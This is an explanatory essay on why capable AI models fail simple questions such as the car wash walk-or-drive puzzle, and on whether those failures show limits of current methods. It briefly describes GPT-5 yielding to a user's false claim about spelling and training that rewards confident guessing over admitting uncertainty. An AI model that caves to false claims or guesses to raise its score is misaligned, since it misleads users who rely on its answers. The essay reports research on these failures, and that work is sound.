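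If a system gets a question wrong 5 per cent of the time and 20 people try it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of how often the system fails, and so is a single right answer. A tester would need about 30 right answers in a row to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

Dates matter because products change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship reasoning model in July 2026, and unwire.hk reports that it will leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Users may also struggle to tell which model they have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of October, three weeks after OpenAI said it was starting to give free users GPT-6 Luna.

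Reports of successes need the same details. Thousands of agents running on an unreleased model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so it is poor evidence about the answer a free user will get on a phone.

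## Why does a strong model fail an easy question?

The car wash question spread in February 2026 after a user of the social network Mastodon tried it on four chatbots. It reads, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and then asks whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, which seems too obvious to state.

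Researchers have since used the question, and hundreds like it, to find out why a system that can do advanced mathematics gets this wrong.

### The first survey

Within days, the software company Opper put the question to 53 models, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that only 11 correctly answered "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old, cheap model, did better than GPT-5.2, which was wrong all ten times.

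Two Perplexity models gave the right answer, to drive, on the first try, but for a bizarre reason. Their reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. When Opper repeated the question, one of them, Sonar, produced the same argument ten times, but its answer each time was to walk.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". It is hard to know how carefully they read it. Wunderlich remarks that they had two buttons and no time to think. Someone who presses a button at random is right half the time, so if 57 per cent did that and everyone else answered correctly, 71.5 per cent would still be right. Probably fewer people than that pressed at random, and the short distance fooled some of the others. The survey gives reason to doubt that everyone finds the question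 easy, but it doesn't show how well people do when they try.

### What happens when the distance changes

A model might answer "walk" because the need for the car has no effect on its answer, or because that need has some effect, but less than the short distance does. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by varying the distance. They used seven models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI. All seven have public weights, so researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer.

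They asked the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and then did the same for a trip to buy coffee. For each distance they calculated a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score s favours walking. For coffee, s should start high and fall as the shop gets further away. For the car wash, s should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be there to be washed.

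The car wash scores also fell with distance. In all seven models, the car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes (correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97), but the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. Read as natural logarithms, these scores mean it rated walking about 4,400 times as probable as driving for coffee and about 130 times as probable for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car therefore shifted the model a good deal towards driving, but not enough to outweigh its preference for walking at short distances.

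Six of the seven models behaved this way and began to favour driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its curve fell with distance like the others. It was right because it hardly favours walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, where its score was only 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to take the score below zero. Anyone who had asked only the original question would have concluded that this model, unlike the rest, took the car into account.

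These scores describe a model's immediate answer, since the researchers read the probabilities before it wrote anything. In Opper's survey, which also asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten tries. That test used a shorter distance and a different format, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they show that a single right answer from this model is weak evidence that it can answer such questions reliably.

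### How a correct answer can mislead

A model that says "drive" may be responding to the need for the car, or it may tend to recommend driving regardless. To tell which, a tester can ask a matching question in which the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. If the model still says "drive", it was probably right the first time by luck.

Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs about many everyday situations. The two versions of a question differ by a few words at most. In one pair, they changed a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action in each. Ten models then answered every question seven times.

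The resulting measure is called selectivity:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is how often a model chooses the more demanding action (driving, say) when the hidden requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the requirement. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, while a model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the car wash one. GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

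| | Requirement present (pA) | Requirement removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) The human score is probably a little too high, because the same people's ratings decided which pairs went into the test. Nine of the ten models scored below it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched it.

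All ten models acted on a requirement that was no longer there more often than they missed a real one, as in the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but acted on an absent one 18 per cent of the time, which dropped it from first place on the ordinary measure to fourth on the paired one.

The original failure still occurs in questions of the car wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. On the 16 pairs of this kind, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47 per cent of the time when the requirement applied, and Llama 4 Scout 28 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. When a question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

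AI graders can make the same error as the models they grade. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers. When its instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied. It made no mistakes when the instructions left the requirement out.

### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the problem salience bias. Conspicuous details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating and overlook something that makes the plan impossible. Their benchmark has 1,145 such requests, which involve things like carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include quantities, prices or schedules that invite arithmetic. A model succeeds if it points out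 the problem and declines to produce a plan.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 per cent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 per cent of the time.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. While building the benchmark, the researchers had a strong model attempt each request. They could keep the request if the model failed, but if it noticed the trap, they had another model rewrite the request to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. Every request also contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't detect objections to sound requests, the most common mistake in Li's pairs.

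Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Models were misled more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. In a separate set of questions, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 per cent as they weakened the misleading detail. Both results suggest that a model's answer depends on the relative strength of the misleading detail and the unstated requirement.

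Models sometimes fail a question even though they clearly have the relevant knowledge. In many failures, the model's response mentioned the problem and then gave the user a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues took those cases from four models and either pointed out the trap or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. All four models then gave a sound answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

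The researchers conclude that salience bias suppresses knowledge the models already have. But they asked again only where the model had already mentioned the problem, so their evidence covers only some of the failures. For Claude Opus 4.6, those cases made up 13 per cent of the requests. It carried out another 41 per cent without objection, and the researchers didn't ask it directly about those. A model this capable probably has information about whether a slotted spoon holds water, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

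An older result looks like the same weakness. In 2024, Apple's researchers gave models their problem about the five small kiwis, and some models subtracted those five from the total because the number was there, much as later models used the 50 metres. Newer models seem harder to distract with details that suggest no particular answer. Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to their questions as a control, such as a remark that the couch had a light grey cover, and no model's accuracy changed by more than about two percentage points. But these clauses contained nothing to calculate with, and Wu's results show that irrelevant numbers still mislead models. Neither team tested the 2026 models on Apple's arithmetic problems.

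### Does a better prompt fix it?

If a model has the knowledge, different instructions might bring it out. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts for each set of instructions. Given only the question (with the distance changed to 100 metres), the model always recommended walking. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding facts about the user, including that her Honda was parked in the driveway, raised the share of correct answers to 30 per cent. Telling it instead to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, without those facts, raised the share to 85 per cent.

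The written answers suggest that the model's success depended on how it described the task. In all 17 successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described it as getting the person there. A language model's next words depend on the words it has already written, so once it has stated the goal as getting the car there, "drive" becomes a likely continuation.

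The order in which a model reasons and answers matters for the same reason. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the four-step instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the same instructions inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a real job-interview coaching product, the score was zero with one user profile and 30 per cent with another. The product's prompt encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one case the model wrote "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

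Wu and colleagues also found large gains from prompting on the two models they tried. Simply telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible helped most, and forcing it to give an explicit verdict on feasibility helped least.

All of these gains come from questions in which the hidden requirement applies, so they can't show whether the prompt made the model more discerning or just more cautious. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models using their pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. In that combination, DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps, which is close to what Jo's instructions did. A prompt to list the necessary conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on their looser set of 500 questions, but it lowered selectivity by 0.04 on the pairs. The two tests also differed in format and grading,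 so pairing may not be the only reason for the different results.

A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it started answering as though the hidden requirement always applied. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

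Li's results don't refute Jo's. Sonnet 4.5 went from never right to nearly always right on one question, but three of Li's four models already got over 90 per cent of the hidden requirements, so they had little room to improve on that half of the test. Someone would have to run the four-step method on the gift card version as well to find out what it does.

### Letters and tokens

Letter counting is a different problem. GPT-5 has trouble identifying the states that contain an R largely because a model reads tokens, not letters. Each token reaches the model as a number, and if "Minnesota" is a single token, nothing in its number shows that the word has nine letters or that none of them is an R. A person can look at the letters in the word, but the model has to learn spellings indirectly, from training text that spells words out or discusses their spelling.

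A model can get around this by writing the name one letter at a time, which usually makes each letter its own token, or by running a short program to count the letters. A failure to count letters is therefore weak evidence about a model's reasoning. Tokens don't explain why GPT-5 accepted a user's false claim that Vermont has no R. It was giving in to pressure, which is a separate fault. Tokens don't explain the car wash answers either, because that question doesn't depend on spelling.

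### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. A child who understands other people's beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confuses her. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. It lists tokenization, prompt format and output limits among the things that can make a model fail a test of an ability it has.

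In Jo's first experiment, for example, each time Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was on foot. Given no special instructions, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. The question was a strong hint, as Jo admits, but it didn't contain the answer. Sonar, by contrast, answered correctly, but its argument about calories showed no sign of the relevant competence.

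van Duijn and colleagues warn of two opposite errors. One is to read human qualities into a model's output too readily. The other is to dismiss an ability because a machine does not have it in a human way, or to hold the machine to a standard that people don't meet. A critic who takes one "walk" as proof that a model understands nothing about cars should be ready to say the same of more than a quarter of Opper's 10,000 respondents.

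Companies' defenders can also misuse the distinction by calling every failure a lapse in performance. To support that claim, they need to show conditions in which the model answers such questions correctly, reliably and for the right reason. Wu's direct questions partly meet that standard, and a high selectivity score would be better evidence. Whether or not the failure is a lapse in performance, a user who follows the advice arrives at the car wash without a car.

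### Where unevenness might come from

None of this explains why training produces models with such uneven abilities. Andrej Karpathy attributed the unevenness to companies putting most of their effort into tasks that software can check. Others have looked for causes in how neural networks learn.

In Gans's mathematical model of uneven AI performance (*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, 2026), a system has correct answers at scattered points and has to guess in the gaps between them. Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge, half of them 2 metres long and half 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the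 distance. Models could therefore improve steadily on average and still surprise their users with mistakes.

This is economic theory, and Gans did not test it on any AI system. It also doesn't fully fit the car wash failure. A gap in coverage should make a model fail whatever the wording of the question, yet Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0 to 85 per cent without any new facts.

In an October 2026 experiment, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos studied the learning process itself by training very small networks on an artificial game. Each round shows a board with numbers in five slots. To predict what kind of board comes next, a network must remember earlier rounds and know whether the total in slot 1 is low, middle or high. The other four totals are irrelevant. Tsiokos knew the correct answer for every possible board, whereas nobody knows the correct answer to every question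 a chatbot could be asked.

Tsiokos used a simple program called a probe to test which totals it could read from a network's internal activity. The probe could read the slot 1 total about a third of the time before training and 97 to 98 per cent of the time afterwards. For the other slots, its success rate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. Training had made the networks better at the part of the arithmetic that the task rewarded and worse at the rest.

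The networks' predictions were excellent on average but badly wrong after certain sequences of boards. The networks also misread some individual boards. In one set of three networks, 92 per cent of these misreadings were of boards with totals close to the boundaries between low, middle and high, although fewer than 4 per cent of all boards have such totals.

A network could contain the right information and still make wrong predictions. Tsiokos trained some networks to work out all five totals as a second task, but did not feed the results into the prediction. Three of these networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Once Tsiokos connected the totals to the prediction, the errors fell to 117, 43 and 39. Further training could also destroy a skill. In one test, part of a network computed every total correctly. After a single training step aimed only at better predictions, it was correct on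 just 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 cases in three runs. Gentler training methods did less damage.

These results may not explain the car wash case, although in both a model can have a fact available and not use it. The networks had a different design from a chatbot and about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a chatbot's billions. Each condition had only three networks, and many of the failures remained unexplained. Tsiokos says that whether larger systems behave this way still needs testing.

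*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys explanations for reasoning failures in language models. It traces biases to three sources: human errors in the training text, the design of the network, and training on the preferences of human raters, who have their own biases. It also describes models as weak at suppressing a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one, which fits the habit of answering "walk" whenever the distance is short. Some researchers attribute this weakness to training models to predict the next token, because the usual continuation is normally the right one. That is plausible, but the car wash studies didn't test it. They examined only inputs and outputs, and nobody has yet traced the answer through a large model's internal workings.

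### The models nobody has tested

There is good evidence that a conspicuous detail can outweigh an unstated requirement, because two teams found this with different methods and many models. There is also good evidence that the wording of the prompt can change the outcome. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. None of the studies included GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. These newer models may do much better, since scores have risen quickly elsewhere and two older models already got every car-wash-type question in Li's pairs right.

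The effect of longer reasoning is also uncertain. Li and colleagues left each model on its default setting and did not vary how long it could think. Horrocks's product tests suggest that more thinking can help, but each test was run only once.

The original question is now a poor test of a new model, which could have learned to say "drive" from ten months of jokes about the question. New pairs of questions, including some about errands to the car wash that don't need a car, would be much better.

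## Do the failures show a limit of the current approach?

A model may fail the car wash question because its makers haven't fixed the problem yet, or because their way of building AI can't fix it. Only the second would be bad news for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. To get from a list of failures to that conclusion, a critic needs three premises:

1. The failures are systematic, not random.
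2. They come from the way companies train the models.
3. More training of the same kind won't remove them.

The controlled studies of simple failures support the first premise fairly well, at least for models up to April 2026. The claim that training causes the failures is plausible but less certain, since nobody has traced a wrong answer through a large model's internal workings.

The dispute is mostly about whether more training of the same kind would help, and the answer depends largely on what counts as the same kind. In 2022 it meant larger networks and more text. Companies have since added reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and software that checks answers, so a criticism that was correct about the 2022 method may not apply to the current one.

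### Poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. In his example, a programmer asks a model that may do extremely well on programming tests to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it brings back the first.

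Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first student, he says, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that researchers who want good scores at launch design training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This would do little harm if models generalised well, but if they don't, their scores will be much better than their work.

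People also need far less practice than AI models. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have supplied much of what driving requires, such as good vision, but people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and those skills are too recent to have evolved. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens is given roughly 200,000 times as much text.

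Companies can partly make up for poor generalisation by giving their systems more practice. A system that needs 200,000 times as much practice as a person can still overtake people in fields where practice is easy to provide, such as mathematics. Poor generalisation matters most where examples are scarce and results take years to appear, as in diplomacy or running a company, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers those fields too.

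Models also seem to generalise better than they did when Sutskever spoke in November 2025. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent in eight months. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a company can train a model on thousands of similar games, and a new proof is still within mathematics. Sutskever doubts that skill in one field carries over to judgement in another, and neither result tests that.

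He thinks that making today's systems 100 times larger wouldn't transform everything, but he isn't predicting that AI will stall. He takes human learning as proof that something better is possible, and says he has ideas about how to do it but can't discuss them. The one obstacle he mentions is that neurons may do more computing than scientists think. In his view, the limit is in the current approach, and one good idea could remove it.

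Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that language models' bizarre errors show that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours. She contrasts people, who are curious, have bodies, care about consequences and constantly intervene in the world to see what happens, with language models, which passively predict the next token. That describes pretraining well but reinforcement learning less well, because there the model acts and the outcome of its actions changes its weights. Mitchell also grants that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds. And a system can think differently from people without thinking worse, as chess programs have shown since the 1990s.

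### Learning from text instead of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the most sweeping claim. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system that learned only from language would always fall far short of people, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". On 16 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, he still told an audience in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

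He often supports this with a calculation, which IT之家 reported again in late November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes). A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data by eye as the largest models take in from text.

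However, a byte of vision usually contains much less information than a byte of text. A child's view of the living room hardly changes from one moment to the next, which is why software can compress video so much. People who are blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and become as intelligent as anyone else. They can still touch, hear and act on things, so their case counts against the calculation more than against the general idea that intelligence needs contact with the world.

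Leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, but LeCun has a separate argument about video. A model can predict the next word by assigning a probability to every token on a fixed list. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. Video generators make up plausible details instead. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes his conclusion that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

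In the same July 2026 talk, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from sensors. That claim looks too strong after GPT-6.2 Astra successfully controlled a simulated humanoid in 61 of 100 episodes, although a simulator is simpler than the real world.

#### What LeCun is building

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion. AMI works on world models, systems that predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. LeCun's design for these models is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

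A recent example is the small system that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built with LeCun. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and an action, such as moving a robot arm to the left, and predicts the list for the next frame, ẑ. Training reduces the squared distance between prediction and reality:

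‖ẑ − z‖²

Because the system never has to draw the next frame, the encoder can leave out the leaves. But it can also leave out everything else by giving every frame the same numbers, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second penalty, which grows unless the lists of numbers for many different frames spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

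To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tests many sequences of actions in the predictor, and refines those predicted to end closest to the goal. It then carries out the first few actions, observes the result, and makes a new plan.

The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large vision model, with competitive results. The tests were simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm and finding the way between two rooms. The model's prediction error also rose sharply when it was shown physically impossible events, so it had learned something about how objects behave. These are good results for such a small system, but it is far from matching a cat, the standard LeCun often applies to language models.

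The design also shares a weakness with language models. Each predicted state feeds into the next prediction, so errors build up over long plans. LeCun has made this complaint about language models since 2023. If every token has a chance e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This argument assumes that the errors can't be repaired. If each of the Riemann proof's 17 million lines had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 24 million, but Claude could find and repair its errors with the help of Lean.

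JEPAs also have some theoretical support. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a system of this type recovers the true variables behind what it sees, such as the positions of objects, in a broad class of artificial worlds whose variables change by fixed rules plus random noise. The real world may not belong to that class.

AMI has little to show customers so far. VentureBeat reports that it has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla, but in September 2026 a co-founder said the company was still researching and building. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* adds that he gave no product plans or timetable. LeCun now has a large financial interest in the failure of the rival approach, so his unsupported claims about language models deserve much the same skepticism as Altman's.

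#### Impossible or just inefficient?

LeCun's own recent research makes "never" harder to defend. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) compares how different networks arrange what they have learned. For example, a vision model might place dogs close to wolves and far from teapots, and the question is whether a model that has only read about them does the same.

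A text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched the vision models more closely than any language model in the comparison, the largest of which had 72 billion. It was trained on pairs of texts about the same scene. On the same collection of text, it needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to match the vision models equally well. LeCun calls next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to this kind of knowledge.

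An inefficient method can still succeed. He also finds that language models come to resemble vision models as they grow, though only through sheer size. The JEPA that beat them was also trained only on text, although someone had to know which texts described the same picture. Both findings suggest that text contains a good deal of the structure of the visible world. They don't refute LeCun, because a model can arrange concepts much as a vision model does and still fall far short of human-level intelligence. But they suggest that this part of the dispute is about cost, which AI companies have so far been willing to pay. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) rejects the choice between the two kinds of system, treating language models as a special case of world models with a continuous path from one to the other.

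### Always the first day at work

Nick Bostrom has complained that working with AI is like having a brilliant recruit on a permanent first day. This reflects how companies build and sell AI. They train a model, freeze its weights and release it. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the model doesn't learn from its users after that. It can use what it has read in the current session, but the next session starts afresh unless the software around the model has saved notes.

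Continual learning means a model keeps changing with experience, without anyone retraining it from scratch. Researchers often call it a major missing component of modern AI, according to the abstract of the 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*

Notes may not be an adequate substitute. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first one tries, fails and writes notes for the second, who tries, adds to the notes and passes them on. However long the line, the notes will never let the next student play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to get into that student's own brain.

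The analogy fits skills that people can't put into words. But much office work is already in words, and a model can read a thousand pages of notes far faster than a new employee can. During the Navier–Stokes project, about 10,000 agents built on each other's ideas for 88 hours without any change to their weights. Written notes can therefore support very difficult work for several days. Nobody has shown that they can support what a person learns over two years in a job, such as which colleague's estimates to trust.

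Companies could also retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on records of its recent work. But new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tsiokos saw it in his tiny networks, where a single careless training step could ruin a skill. People rarely lose old skills when they learn new ones. Patel also warns that users could slip malicious behaviour into a model that learns from them.

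Sutskever builds his idea of superintelligence around this kind of learning. He points out that people aren't AGIs in the usual sense, because each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning more. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This differs from Bostrom's meaning, since such a system would exceed people at learning well before it exceeded them at most kinds of work.

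The gap between the two meanings might close quickly. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned different jobs and then pooled what they had learned, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even without recursive self-improvement. People can't merge their minds like that. Continual learning could therefore be the last big obstacle. If so, today's models might be further from superintelligence than their proofs suggest, but need only one more discovery to reach it.

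Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that AI would transform the world even if its abilities stayed roughly where they are and it never learned on the job, because people would build their work around what it can do. He may well be right, but a technology can transform the world without being superintelligent. Learning a job over months is a large part of intellectual work, and today's products can't do it the way people can. Of the weaknesses in this debate, this one fits the critics' argument best. It affects every conversation, has lasted since the first ChatGPT, and doesn't go away when the user rewords the question. But nobody has shown that the current approach can't overcome it.

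### Proofs that some error is unavoidable

Critics sometimes cite mathematical proofs that language models must hallucinate. The two best-known ones prove different things.

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, constructs a world in which every model of a given kind is wrong infinitely often. It lists the models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. It then defines the true answer to q₁ to be different from h₁'s answer, the true answer to q₂ to be different from the answers of h₁ and h₂, the true answer to q₃ to be different from those of the first three models, and so on. In this world h₃ is wrong about q₃ and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own place in the list onwards.

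The argument is valid, but its assumptions strongly favor its conclusion. It needs infinitely many questions and a set of true answers chosen to make the models wrong. It also defines hallucination as any output that differs from the true answer, so "I don't know" counts. The same argument applies to every computer program, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, so it can't show that AI must stay below human level.

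*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, is closer to real life. They start with an easier task than writing. Someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and the model has to sort them. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can attempt this by accepting the statements it rates above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

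rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − (small corrections)

For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones only if it has seen the fact often enough. As a rule of thumb, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

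This proof covers models straight after pretraining. It assumes that each question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and that the models' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that statements they rate at 30 per cent turn out true about 30 per cent of the time. Both assumptions are reasonable for pretraining. But a finished product can refuse to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program with a database of facts and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

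They blame the persistence of guessing largely on the way people mark tests. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth none. Training for high scores therefore rewards guessing. Their remedy is to choose a level of confidence, t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average value of an answer that is right with probability p is then

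p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a mistake costs three points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, so the model does better to decline, while one with an 80 per cent chance gains 0.2.

Gemini 4 Argon declines most of the questions it can't answer, so companies can get rid of most of this guessing if they accept more unanswered questions. Products with web search can also look up a birthday. The proofs therefore establish that a model can't know everything, which nobody expects even a superintelligence to do. Neither proof shows that a model can't learn what it doesn't know, which would be a serious limit.

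### Do tools prove the critics right?

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need help from symbolic software, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator does. Combinations of the two are called neurosymbolic. In May 2026 Marcus wrote that much of the recent progress probably came more from code interpreters, verification and harnesses than from larger models. He called this "yet another vindication of neurosymbolic AI".

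He has a point. Lean's kernel is the sort of software he recommends, and nobody would trust the Riemann proof without it. Checkers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so even a model working without tools gets part of its skill from them.

But in these systems the neural network generates the ideas and the symbolic part mostly checks them. Lean, a proof checker, has existed since 2013 and had not proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. On ARC-AGI-3, most of the improvement since March came without a special harness. OpenAI's pretraining scores, which involve no tools, improved steeply in 2026.

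Marcus may be claiming that bigger text predictors alone would never be enough, which the companies have conceded in practice by building something else. He may instead mean that the systems they are building now have reached their limit, but those systems include tools, so the success of tools is evidence against that claim.

His explanation still matters for forecasts. If progress depends heavily on checkers, it should slow where nobody can write one, and Marcus expects formal verification to have trouble with less formal problems. The companies would then need another source of reliable feedback on advice, plans and judgement. Human raters are the obvious one, but they can't easily assess work that is better than their own.

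### How much should one failure change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Take the odds that the current approach is limited, meaning that it can't reach superintelligence without a major new idea. When new evidence arrives, multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

(probability of the evidence if the approach is limited) / (probability of the evidence if it isn't)

With a billion people using chatbots, some absurd answer was almost certain to go viral whether or not the current approach is limited. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much such an answer should change the view of someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the approach is limited.

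| Evidence | Probability if limited | Probability if not limited | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blunder goes viral | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
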